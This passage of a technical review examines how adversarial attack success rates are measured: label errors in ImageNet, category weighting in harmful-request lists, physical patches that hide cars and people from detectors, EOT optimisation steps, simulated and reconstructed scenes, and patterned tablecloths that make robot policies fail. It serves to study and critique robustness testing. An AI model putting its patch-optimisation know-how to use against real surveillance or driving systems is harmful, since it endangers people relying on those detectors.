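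Other classes have different faults. Every validation image in the "canoe" class shows a kayak. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 images show the same building in Buenos Aires, so those images form a cluster and the ASR for the class depends mostly on one building. The validation set also contains 29 pairs of identical images with different labels. A classifier that gives identical images the same label must get at least one image in each pair wrong.

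In a larger check for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, giving each image as many labels as it needed. For 4,317 images (13.8%), the new labels did not include the original one, and 1,345 of these images showed nothing from any ImageNet class. The project left out most of the wildlife classes that only experts can label, so its result supplements the 12.3% figure for wild animals.

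The new labels aren't final either. The annotators rechecked images where their labels differed from the answers of the language model GPT-4o. For about half of the rechecked images with a single label, they adopted GPT-4o's answer, either in place of their own label or alongside it.

### How wrong labels distort the clean-correct set

A dataset might label a picture of a domestic ferret "black-footed ferret". If a classifier repeats the wrong label, the picture enters the clean-correct set. An attack that changes the answer to "polecat" then counts as a success, even though "polecat" is arguably the better answer, since domestic ferrets descend from polecats. If the classifier answers "polecat" before any attack, the tester leaves the picture out. The set therefore includes mislabeled images only when the model repeats the wrong label.

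EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, has nearly the same accuracy on the 31,250 relabelled images by the original labels (90.1%) and the new ones (90.0%), but it is right by both on only 84.4%. Another 5.8% of the images, or about one in 16 of its clean-correct set, count as correct only by the original label. The true share may be higher, because Kisel and colleagues accept any answer for an image that shows nothing from the 1,000 classes. For GPT-4o, which had no special training on ImageNet's labels, the share is about one in 21.

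If a share $w$ of the clean-correct set has wrong labels, the measured rate is

$$\text{ASR} = (1-w)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{right labels}} + w\,\text{ASR}_{\text{wrong labels}}$$

None of these studies measured attack success separately for images with right and wrong labels. An image with a wrong label may have a small margin, since its true class is often close to the labelled one. Suppose the attack succeeds on 40% of images with right labels and 70% of those with wrong ones. If 6.4% of the labels are wrong ($w = 0.064$), the ASR is 41.9%, almost 2 points too high. This bias is slightly larger than the standard error for 1,000 images, and testing more images wouldn't remove it.

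The error can be much larger for a single class. The pictures labeled "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets, so even a precisely measured ASR for that class describes attacks on domestic ferrets. Rankings of classes by robustness have the same problem, especially among wild animals.

Pictures with several objects cause another kind of false success. The annotators gave 37.9% of the relabelled images more than one label. Brama and colleagues describe a picture labelled "harvester" that a model classifies as "hay" after an attack, and the picture does show hay. The attack changed the model's output from one correct label to another, but the usual ASR counts this the same as a change from "harvester" to "goldfish".

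### Birds against animals

If similar classes are easier to confuse, attacks should succeed more often on datasets with fine-grained labels. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) compared a dataset of 200 bird species with one of 50 kinds of animal. They fine-tuned a ResNet-152 on each and attacked both networks with small repeated gradient steps, using a budget of 0.01. Accuracy fell from 81% to 31% on birds and from 93.5% to 70.5% on animals.

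The bird model had lower clean accuracy, so we should compare the drops relative to clean accuracy. This gives an estimated ASR of 62% for birds and 25% for animals, a gap that isn't just an arithmetic effect of the different starting accuracies. But the bird set had four times as many classes and only 5,395 training images (about 27 per class), compared with 22,206 for animals (about 444 per class). A model trained on so few examples per class might be easy to attack even if the classes looked nothing alike.

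More recently, Yu and colleagues used PGD to attack four image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers for a classifier or a language model to use. They tested each one on the same 200 bird species and on CIFAR-100, whose classes are mostly broader. The ASRs in the table are again estimates from the drop in accuracy.

| Encoder | CIFAR-100, clean / attacked | Birds, clean / attacked | ASR, CIFAR-100 | ASR, birds |
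|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 93.1% / 50.8% | 89.0% / 24.9% | 45% | 72% |
| CoCa | 86.9% / 52.2% | 79.9% / 23.4% | 40% | 71% |
| DINOv2 | 93.4% / 42.4% | 91.6% / 25.9% | 55% | 72% |
| ViT trained on ImageNet | 89.8% / 72.2% | 88.8% / 73.9% | 20% | 17% |

Clean accuracy doesn't explain the result for the first three encoders. DINOv2 is only 1.7 points less accurate on birds before the attack but 16.5 points less accurate after it. The ViT's clean accuracies are also about equal, and it is slightly harder to attack on birds.

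Yu and colleagues suggest that the ViT benefits from its training on carefully labelled, fine-grained data. ImageNet includes 59 classes of birds, so the ViT did have to learn to tell similar birds apart. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on one encoder. The two datasets also differ in more than their labels, since the bird set has twice as many classes and CIFAR-100's pictures are tiny.

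Ma and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-100 by keeping the images and the model the same and merging only the labels. The advantage of coarse labels shrank from 16 points to 3 when the attack tried to change the coarse label. Coarse labels may therefore protect a model much less than the comparison of birds with other pictures suggests, at least against an attacker who knows which mistakes count.

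### Uneven categories of harmful requests

The lists of harmful requests often used to test language models can have uneven categories too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has ten categories of fraud, such as phishing emails and fake invoices, and one category for weapons, with ten requests in each. If an attack succeeds on half of the fraud requests and a tenth of the weapons requests, the overall ASR is 46%. With equal weight for fraud and weapons, it would be 30%. Balancing the number of requests per category doesn't help, because every category already has ten. The decision to split fraud into ten categories and keep weapons as one gave fraud ten times the weight of weapons in the overall ASR.

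## Physical trials under changing light, distance and angle

Nearly all the attacks described so far change the numbers in an image file, and the model receives exactly those numbers. In a physical attack, the attacker changes a real object, for example by sticking a printed pattern (an adversarial patch) on a car. A camera then captures the image, which depends on distance, angle, light and the camera's settings. A physical ASR is therefore an average over the conditions the tester chose.

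### What a camera does to a pattern

An object twice as far away looks half as wide and half as high, so it covers a quarter as many pixels. If a 24 cm patch is 160 pixels wide in a picture taken from 1.5 metres, it is 27 pixels wide from 9 metres. Each pixel then averages the colours of a larger piece of the patch, and small red and green squares merge into brown. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) built patches from larger areas of a single colour to withstand this mixing.

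When a flat patch is viewed at an angle, its apparent width shrinks to 87% of the original at 30° and 50% at 60°, while its height stays the same. This changes the shapes in the pattern as well as their size.

Bright light can reduce contrast through glare or clipping. Glare adds roughly the same amount of light to dark and bright areas. If a dark area sends 10 units of light to the camera and a bright one sends 200, the ratio is 20 to 1. Adding 200 units of glare to both lowers it to less than 2 to 1. Clipping happens when the light exceeds what the camera can record. An 8-bit image has no values above 255, so two colours that should have values of 300 and 400 both become 255.

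Printers and sensors also add errors. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, made patches for five objects. Pasted into the image file, the patches lowered the average confidence of two object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66. Printed on a $35,000 industrial printer and photographed, they lowered it only to 0.90. The researchers also photographed an unchanging scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78% of pixels differed from one picture to the next, and the largest single difference was 75 of the 255 levels. Many of the differences are probably too small to matter, but a perturbation limited to 4 or 8 levels tolerates little error of this kind.

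### Expectation over Transformation

The standard remedy is to compute the pattern for many conditions at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their method Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Let $t$ be a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change of brightness, and let $c$ be the label the attacker wants. EOT looks for the altered pattern $x'$ that maximises

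$$E_{t}\left[\log P(c \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

Here $d$ measures the visible colour difference from the original $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference counts. The attacker can't compute the average exactly, so the procedure samples it:

1. Draw a batch of random conditions.
2. Calculate how the current pattern would look under each one.
3. Compute the gradient of the average score with respect to the pattern.
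4. Change the pattern slightly in that direction, and repeat with new conditions.

For a solid object, the pattern is its surface colouring, and the transformation renders the object from a random viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from 2015, with randomly chosen target labels.

| Test | Objects or images | Views of each | Success rate | Standard deviation between objects |
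|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images, transformed by computer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% | 4.4 points |
| Solid objects, rendered | 200 | 100 | 83.4% | 21.7 points |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 1 | 100 | 82% | – |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 1 | 100 | 59% | – |

Another 16% of the turtle photos and 31% of the baseball photos got some other wrong label, so the untargeted rates would be 98% and 90%. The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects in every photo, so the viewpoints alone probably didn't cause the failures.

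Sampling only 100 views of each rendered object would give a standard deviation of about 3 points, so nearly all of the 21.7 comes from differences between objects. The printed objects have no standard deviation of their own because each gives just one rate. If they vary as much as the rendered ones, the average of two has a standard error of about 15 points. The turtle and the baseball therefore prove that robust physical attacks exist, but not how often they work. Athalye and colleagues also do not call their photo viewpoints random, since they took the photos while walking around the objects and moving them by hand.

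EOT gives no guarantee outside the conditions it samples. For the printed objects, Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation and up to a doubling or halving of brightness, but varied the simulated camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. Widening the range usually requires a more visible change to the object. Most later patch attacks use some form of EOT, so the failures below occurred with patches that had already been optimized for varied conditions.

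### A car in a car park and in the sun

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to the side and back of a car. A camera moved through a quarter circle around the car at a distance of four metres, while the screens showed patches computed for the camera's current position. A video frame counted as a success if the detector YOLOv2 detected no car in it.

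The test was repeated outdoors at noon on a sunny day. Each row in the table represents a set of patches trained to lower a different part of the detector's output.

| Score that the patches lower | Underground car park | Noon sun |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that a box contains any object | 40% | 15% |
| Score for "car" | 41.3% | 21.6% |
| Product of the two | 80% | 23.2% |

Hoory and colleagues attribute the drop to sunlight reflecting off the screens. That is the most likely cause of a drop this large, but each column covers only one place and one occasion. The team had also chosen the patches that did best in earlier car-park tests, so some decline was likely in any new place.

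Their other results show that the rate can change a lot even when the light stays the same. In the car park, a single patch hid the car in 90% of frames filmed from the side. When they replaced it with two patches, each computed for half of that range of angles, the rate fell to 12%.

### Nearer, farther and from the side

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 patches designed to hide people from detectors. Their 540 frames covered distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, five levels of light, and angles from −90° to 90°. Average precision, a summary of how well the detector finds people, rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved away. People are normally harder to detect from farther away, so this rise is strong evidence that the patches lost their effect with distance. The patches were most effective within about 30° of head-on.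 The 18 frames per patch were too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle.

Two other studies found that patches worked better from farther away. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a printed 24 cm patch on people at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and angles of −30°, 0° and 30°. They ran 20 trials at each of the nine combinations and reported higher success at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5. All three distances are short for a surveillance camera.

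Biton and colleagues ran 81 trials, one for every combination of three projectors, three light levels, three distances and three angles. The target was a model car 33 cm long, and the detector was YOLOv3. They used analysis of variance, which compares how much results differ between the levels of a factor with how much they differ for other reasons. It gives each factor a p-value, the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the factor had no effect.

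| Factor | Levels | Median fall in the detector's confidence | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.5 / 1 / 1.5 m | 0.7% / 15.9% / 76.5% | about 0.000000000000002 |
| Projector | 1,800 / 3,000 / 6,000 lumens | 6.7% / 9.2% / 29.6% | 0.09 |
| Angle | −20° / 0° / 20° | 10.5% / 45.5% / 6.3% | 0.11 |
| Room light | 100 / 200 / 400 lux | 12.7% / 10.6% / 8.9% | 0.33 |

A 33 cm model car at 1.5 metres looks as large as a 4.5-metre car at about 20 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector did not find the model car even without a patch. The attack therefore did best at the edge of the detector's range, where a small disturbance may be enough. Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on people whom the detector could still find at 9 metres, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

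A fall in confidence also differs from an ASR. Suppose the detector reports a car when its confidence is above 0.5. It still reports the car after a 42% fall from 0.95 to 0.55, but misses it after an 18% fall from 0.55 to 0.45.

The direction of a tilt can matter. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested printed patches on household objects in a fixed indoor scene. The detector did not find a cup when the patch faced the camera. It also missed the cup when the patch was tilted 30° one way, but a 30° tilt the other way brought its average confidence back to 0.43. A tester who tried only one direction could have reported either complete success or frequent failure at 30°, depending on which one they chose.

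### Why studies disagree about light

Hoory and colleagues found that sunlight ruined their attack. In Zheng and colleagues' trials, patches weakened steadily as the light grew brighter. But Biton and colleagues concluded that their attack was robust to lighting. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each pattern reaches the camera.

A printed patch reflects a fixed share of the light that falls on it, so it brightens along with its surroundings, and a camera that shortens its exposure to match will record nearly the same picture. Schack and colleagues fixed their camera's exposure and varied the room light from 4 to 61 lux. Dimming the room made little difference, but once the image began to clip, the detector did as well as it had without a patch. All of their light levels were below the dimmest setting in the projector study, so the lux level alone can't explain the result.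 The light level at which an image clips also depends on the camera's exposure.

The colour of the light also affected the attack. The printed patch stopped working under some blue to violet lamp settings, although changing the picture's hue digitally had only a slight effect. In one matched pair of images, the detector's mean average precision (lower means a stronger attack) was 0.40 under a coloured lamp and 0.14 in the closest digital imitation.

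A screen gives off roughly the same light in a car park as in the sun. In sunlight, the camera shortens its exposure to suit the bright surroundings, so the screen looks dim, and reflections cover what is left of the pattern. A projected patch fades in bright light too, because the projector only adds to the light already on the surface. How well the patch works also depends on the colour of that surface. Biton and colleagues reduced a detector's confidence to zero on white, light grey and yellow cups but only by about 45% on a blue one.

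They tested a narrow range of light levels. The brightest was four times the dimmest, while direct sun, at around 100,000 lux, is about 250 times brighter than their brightest setting. They also computed a new patch under each set of conditions by projecting a pattern, photographing the result, and adjusting the pattern until the detector's confidence fell, which lets the attack adapt to the light. Hoory and colleagues ran a harder test by taking patches prepared for one environment into another.

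Light may still have an effect despite the p-value of 0.33. The median fall in confidence shrank from 12.7% to 8.9% as the room grew brighter, which is the expected direction. If Biton and colleagues analysed each factor separately, the large differences due to distance counted as unexplained noise in the test for light and could have hidden a moderate effect. The result for angle suggests this happened, since medians as different as 10.5%, 45.5% and 6.3% still gave a p-value of 0.11. The study also ran each combination only once, so it has no direct measure of how much results would vary between repeats.

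Bright light can even help an attacker who aims it at the camera. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) shone a projector into the lens, and reflections inside the lens placed a pattern on the image. The camera's automatic exposure then darkened the rest of the scene, which made the pattern stand out. Success reached 100% at short range but fell sharply with distance. Their equipment could inject a pattern of 32 by 32 projector pixels from one metre, and by their formula the pattern shrinks to 16 by 16 at two metres.

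These explanations fit the results, but none of the studies tested them directly. A direct test would present the same pattern to the same camera on paper, on a screen and by projector, in light ranging from indoor levels to full sun.

### Blank screens and random noise

A physical trial has no clean-correct set, because the camera never records the same moment both with and without the patch. Instead, the tester has to measure how often the model fails without an attack under matching conditions. Here is an invented example for a detector of people:

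| Distance | People missed, no attack | People missed, with patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 2% | 62% | 60 points |
| 9 metres | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

Without the second column, the patch would seem to work better at 9 metres than at 2. If the patch never causes the detector to find someone it would otherwise miss, it hides 61% of the people the detector would have found at 2 metres and 25% of those it would have found at 9 metres.

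Real tests have this problem. In Schack and colleagues' scene, the average confidence for a vase was only 0.14 before any attack and zero with a patch, and they dropped the vase from further tests. Hoory and colleagues report no rate for frames of the car with blank screens, so we don't know in how many of the successful frames in the sun YOLOv2 would have missed the car anyway. If there were any, the patches were even less effective in the sun than the 15% to 23% suggests. Yan and colleagues say that the detector found volunteers who wore no patch, but they don't give a rate for each distance and angle.

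Bagley and colleagues designed a laboratory protocol for such comparisons. They placed life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a room with controlled light and attached a screen to show the patches. The cut-outs stay still, and the screen can switch patches without moving. The camera recorded from 2 to 9 metres, from 45° on either side, and from 20° above and below. For each patch, the researchers averaged the detector's highest confidence score over the frames, then did the same for a black screen and for random noise.

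The black screen shows how well the detector works at a given distance and angle when a dark rectangle covers part of the body. Random noise adds a busy, unoptimised pattern. The difference in results between the noise and a trained patch shows how much of the effect comes from the attack's optimisation.

As distance increased, detection became less reliable even when the screen showed no trained patch, and the trained patches lost much of their effect. Neither trend was smooth. At some distances, a patch did much better or worse than at neighbouring ones. Bagley and colleagues suggest lighting and losses in the imaging process as possible causes.

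Their digital tests show how much a random patch can lower a detector's average precision. They applied AdvPatch, an older patch trained against YOLOv2, to photographs of people and measured average precision with several detectors. The score without a patch is 100 by definition.

| Detector | Random noise | AdvPatch | Share of the fall that noise also causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.2 | 25.0 | 10% |
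| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 72.6 | 20% |
| DETR | 77.7 | 51.2 | 46% |
| YOLOv5x | 88.4 | 80.7 | 60% |

AdvPatch has a far larger effect than a noise patch on the detector it was trained on, but more than half of its apparent effect on YOLOv5x comes from putting any busy rectangle on a person. Anyone who tested transfer attacks without a random patch for comparison would attribute the whole effect to the attack.

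The protocol is itself limited because cardboard is flat, a lit screen doesn't behave like printed cloth, and an average confidence score doesn't measure how often a person escapes detection. Bagley and colleagues also tried their patches on real people and found that the patches failed under most of the rotations and changes of position they tested.

### Many frames, few independent trials

Physical trials include effects that a digital test omits or can only approximate, such as a particular printer's colours or the reflections on a screen. They are also slow and expensive, so most use few objects and sites. Athalye and colleagues printed two objects. Biton and colleagues' analysis of variance covers one model car in one laboratory, and their outdoor test adds a parked car and a stop sign. Hoory and colleagues' main results come from one car. They also tried two others in the car park,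 where the best success rate fell from 80% to 71% for one and 51% for the other.

Large frame counts can hide how small these samples are. Hoory and colleagues' training video had 471 frames but, at 20 frames per second, lasted only about 24 seconds. If a test video of the same length gave an ASR of 80%, treating its frames as independent would give a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which is far too small given the design effect. The result would also describe only one car on one day, however precisely it was estimated.

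The camera's path also affects the attack success rate. In some of Hoory and colleagues' tests, the attack mostly worked in the middle of the route, where the back of the car was in full view, and failed towards the sides. An operator who slowed down behind the car would have recorded more successful frames and reported a higher rate with the same patches. Computing a rate for each angle and then averaging those rates with fixed weights would prevent this.

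Yan and colleagues avoid the problem by running a fixed number of trials at each position. Twenty trials per position still leave a wide confidence interval. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is about 9 points, so modest differences between positions could be due to chance. Trials repeated without moving the person or the camera would also form a cluster.

Weak results may go unpublished. Bagley and colleagues tested in the laboratory whether their patches would fool detectors they had not trained on, but write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". If other groups also leave out weak results, published physical success rates will be too high on average, and larger samples within each study won't correct that.

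## Rendered scenes and simulated conditions

In physical trials, testers can't photograph one patch thousands of times while changing a single condition at a time. They can do this with a renderer, a program that draws a three-dimensional scene as a camera would see it. They keep the attack fixed, change only the distance or only the weather, and can render every view again without the patch. The results are useful only if the model responds to rendered images as it would to photographs.

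### Patches in real photographs

For *APRICOT* (2019), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues printed 60 patches, each designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of them in public places. The researchers also pasted the patches digitally into ordinary images. The table shows how often patches made for the detector Faster R-CNN led it to report the intended object.

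| Share of the picture covered by the patch | Pasted: images | Pasted: success | Photographed: images | Photographed: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 100 | 7% | 333 | 15% |
| 10% to 20% | 120 | 64% | 9 | 100% |
| Over 20% | 80 | 83% | 2 | 100% |
| All | 300 | 50% | 344 | 17% |

The printed and photographed patches had a higher success rate than the pasted patches in every size group. Their overall rate was lower, at 17% compared with 50%, because the volunteers mostly stood well back, which put 97% of the photographed patches in the smallest group. With that mix of sizes, the pasted patches would have had a success rate of only 9%. The two larger groups contain just 11 photographs, but they hardly affect this calculation.

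Photography did weaken the patches when any reported object counted as a success. By this looser standard, the small patches fooled Faster R-CNN 80% of the time when pasted and 41% when photographed.

The angles are also unevenly represented. Annotators judged 39.1% of the photographs to be nearly head-on, 59.5% to be at 5° to 45°, and 1.5% to be steeper. Braunegg and colleagues report that patches at the steepest angles caused the most false detections of any kind, but this finding is based on only 15 photographs.

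In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) drew digital patches onto 14,651 real road signs in street photographs. They altered each patch to match the sign's position and slant, and the estimated effect of the light on its contrast and brightness. For comparison, they ran a simpler test of the usual kind, which places a clean drawing of a sign on a random background.

With a 10-by-10-inch patch, the ASR against Faster R-CNN was 73.1% in the simple test and 39.2% on the real signs. Against another detector, YOLOF, the rates were 88.6% and 38.9%. Much of the difference comes from lighting. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the ASR rose by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF.

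They checked the realism of their patches against 44 pairs of photographs of signs with and without a real patch. They compared the patches' corners and colours, but not the detectors' outputs. Each street photograph also shows its sign from only one position and in one light, so a tester can't vary either.

### Simulated streets

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, removes that restriction. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced it in *CARLA* (2017) for training and testing self-driving systems, and it lets the user set the sensors, weather and light. Attack researchers have since adopted it. For example, *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) used it to test three attacks on three vehicle detectors.

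Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) went much further in *PADetBench*, which covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors. For each attack in their main experiment, they rendered every combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three places, or 7,200 views. Including every combination is called a crossed design. It makes fog equally common at every distance, so distance can't explain a difference in attack success between fog and sunshine.

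They rendered the same views without an attack and with random noise on the object. They define ASR as the relative fall in recall, which is the share of objects that the detector finds. Some attacks on vehicles had an ASR above 70%, while most attacks on people stayed below 20%. A few rates for people were negative because the detector found people more often with the pattern than without it.

Lian and colleagues generally found lower success rates than the attacks' original papers had reported. When they removed rain, snow, fog, night and long distances from a test on the detector YOLOv7, the attacks became much more effective. An average over the 7,200 views therefore depends on which conditions the grid includes. Giving ten kinds of weather equal weight allows a fair comparison of attacks, but no real street gets each kind equally often.

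### Rebuilding a scene from photographs

CARLA's streets don't correspond to any particular real place. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, instead built their scenes from photographs. They used 3D Gaussian Splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of soft-edged coloured blobs, each with its own position, shape and opacity. Their method has four steps:

1. Photograph the scene from many positions without a patch, and adjust the blobs until the rendered views match the photographs.
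2. Choose one view, called the anchor, and compute an ordinary flat patch for it.
3. Build the patch into the three-dimensional scene.
4. Render the scene from other camera positions and show the pictures to the model.

The third step is difficult because only the anchor view shows how the patched object should look. A patch that floats slightly in front of a road sign would look right from the anchor position but wrong from the side. Yuan and Zhang therefore recolour the blobs on the object's surface without moving them. They add new blobs on a plane fitted to that surface and limit how far these can drift. During this step they also render the scene from other positions and penalise any change outside the patch.

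To test the method, they printed patches for three kinds of road sign and four smaller objects: a book, a binder, a laptop and an envelope. They took about 305 photographs per scene, estimated the camera's position for each, and rendered the same view. They ran a targeted attack on a ViT classifier. They also tried a simpler method, which warps the flat patch to suit the camera's position and pastes it onto the picture.

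| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
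| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Close up and at steep angles, the real patches almost never worked, but the pasted ones succeeded 59.85% of the time. Yuan and Zhang explain that a pasted patch keeps the front-facing appearance that a real patch loses when seen from the side.

That can't be the whole explanation, because steep views from 1 to 3 metres had the highest real success rate of all, at 66.89%. This may be because the bins contain different objects. If most of the close, steep photographs show a book or a laptop and most of the more distant ones show road signs, comparing the two rates compares different objects as well as different distances.

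### One patch, 56% or 6%

The table also shows how much the choice of views can change a result. Suppose a tester photographs the patches from less than a metre away, with 90% of the views frontal (under 15°) and 10% steep (over 45°). The expected ASR is

$$0.9 \times 62.57\% + 0.1 \times 0.19\% \approx 56\%$$

With 10% frontal views and 90% steep ones, the attack success rate is about 6%. Both tests use the same patches and model. With 1,000 independent photographs in each test, the standard errors would be only 1.6 and 0.8 points, so the error bars would not show how much the rate depends on the mix of views.

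Based on the pasted patches, the tester would expect 51% from the first mix and 59% from the second. These estimates miss almost the entire effect and get its direction wrong.

### Errors that cancel

Yuan and Zhang measure agreement as 100% minus the difference between the rendered and the real ASR. AdvScene's overall agreement with the photographs is 99.30%, compared with 93.54% for pasting. But AdvScene's rates are too low in some bins and too high in others, so much of the error cancels in the total. Its average error per bin is 6.3 points, nine times its overall error of 0.7 points. For pasting, the average error per bin is 19.0 points and the overall error is 6.5 points.

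The largest errors are beyond 3 metres, where AdvScene gives 42.17% instead of 24.70% for frontal views and 34.79% instead of 20.24% for angled ones. Pasting is more accurate in both bins. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or camera position have more effect when the object covers few pixels. They base their later conclusions mainly on near and medium distances.

Equal success rates in every bin would still leave some doubt, because the real and rendered patches could succeed in different scenes. If the real patch succeeds in half the photographs and the rendered patch succeeds only in renderings of the other half, the two rates are equal but the outcomes differ in every pair. Since each rendering has a matching photograph, a tester could count the pairs with the same outcome, which is a stricter test.

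Seven scenes are also very few clusters. About 2,100 independent photographs would give the overall rate a standard error of 1.1 points. But if rates vary as much across these seven objects as across the objects that Athalye and colleagues rendered (a standard deviation of 21.7 points), the standard error is about 8 points when the overall rate is used as an estimate for other objects of this kind. All seven objects have a fairly flat surface for the patch, so the check provides little evidence about curved surfaces.

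### Views of 87 scenes

Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects photographed from all sides, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from Waymo, a self-driving car company. They varied nine settings: three for the camera's orientation, three for its position relative to the object, and three for zoom and the placement of the image. Each setting had 91 values, and each value had three noise variants, which gave 9 × 91 × 3 = 2,457 views per scene.

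In the object scenes, the targeted ASR was highest near the anchor view and fell sharply as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera had the least effect, since it rotates the image without much changing the patch's visible area. Larger patches worked better but failed under the same kinds of conditions. Of the techniques for making patches robust, only Expectation over Transformation greatly widened the range of views in which they worked, and most of that improvement came from its geometric changes.

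In the driving scenes, moving the camera one way often weakened the attack more than moving it the other way. A camera in a car views a roadside sign from one side, so the anchor view was already oblique, and moving the camera further in that direction left less of the patch visible. These tests used attacks that hide signs from detectors, but the check against real photographs covered only targeted attacks on a classifier, so the agreement found there may not hold for attacks that hide signs.

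Yuan and Zhang also changed the settings one at a time instead of crossing them, so their views show the effect of distance at the anchor angle and the effect of angle at the anchor distance, but not how the two combine. The real photographs suggest that the combination matters. Going from frontal to steep views lowered the ASR by 62 points at less than a metre and raised it by 6 points at 1 to 3 metres. Crossing all nine settings at 91 values each would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ views, but 2,457 views would cover every combination of 13 distances, 27 directions and 7 heights.

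### Attack gain

For untargeted attacks and attacks that hide objects, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failures that occur without a patch and report the attack gain. In a set of views $B$, it is

$$\text{AG}(B) = \text{ASR}_{\text{patch}}(B) - \text{ASR}_{\text{no patch}}(B)$$

where the second term is the failure rate in the same views without the patch.

The gain excludes ordinary failures, but it is hard to compare between easy and difficult views. Suppose a detector misses 5% of signs without a patch and 45% with one. At a greater distance, it misses 60% without a patch and 100% with one. The gain is 40 points in both cases. But if the patch never helps the detector, it hides 42% of the signs the detector would have found in the first case and all of them in the second. When the detector already misses 90% of signs without a patch, the gain can't exceed 10 points, so the gain may fall at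 long range only because the detector finds few signs there anyway.

A patch can also help the model. If it causes failures in 20% of views and prevents them in another 15%, the failure rate rises by only 5 percentage points. A renderer can produce each view with and without the patch, so a tester can count the two kinds of change separately.

### Robots and a tablecloth

*DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests two policies, programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The attacker puts a pattern on an ordinary object such as a tablecloth, and the robot then tries to complete its task in a simulator. The paper's clean-conditioned ASR covers only the tasks that the robot completes when there is no attack. This is the usual ASR on the clean-correct set, with episodes in place of images.

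Each policy attempted four suites of ten tasks, with each task run from three starting positions, for 30 episodes per combination of policy and suite. The denominators are the clean successes, which range from 18 to 29 across the eight combinations. The last two columns give the failures among those episodes.

| Policy and suite | Clean successes out of 30 | Failures, random natural pattern | Failures, optimised pattern |
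|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Object | 26 | 3 (11.5%) | 18 (69.2%) |
| π0.5, Spatial | 27 | 1 (3.7%) | 9 (33.3%) |
| π0.5, Goal | 29 | 0 (0.0%) | 6 (20.7%) |
| π0.5, Long | 27 | 4 (14.8%) | 16 (59.3%) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 18 | 6 (33.3%) | 18 (100.0%) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 27 | 6 (22.2%) | 16 (59.3%) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 22 | 9 (40.9%) | 14 (63.6%) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 26 | 8 (30.8%) | 15 (57.7%) |

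Xia and colleagues average the eight rates with equal weight and get 57.9%, with a 95% interval of 51.9% to 63.9%. Pooling the episodes gives 112 out of 202, or 55.4%, because the suite with the highest rate has the fewest episodes. The interval is calculated as if all episodes were independent, although the episodes in each suite share one pattern and come in groups of three from the same task.

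The Object suite for OpenVLA-OFT shows a weakness of this measure. With a random pattern, the policy failed in six of the 18 episodes it had completed in the clean run, so the clean-conditioned ASR is 33%. But it also completed eight of the 12 it had failed. Total successes rose from 18 to 20 out of 30, so the attack gain is −7 points.

Chance alone could produce a rate like that 33%. If every episode had a 60% chance of success whatever the pattern, about 40% of the clean successes would fail on the next run. The policy failed all 30 episodes with the optimised pattern, which chance can't explain. For smaller effects, the tester should run the clean scene twice and compare the ASR with the share of successes that turn into failures on the second run.

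### Averages over damaged images

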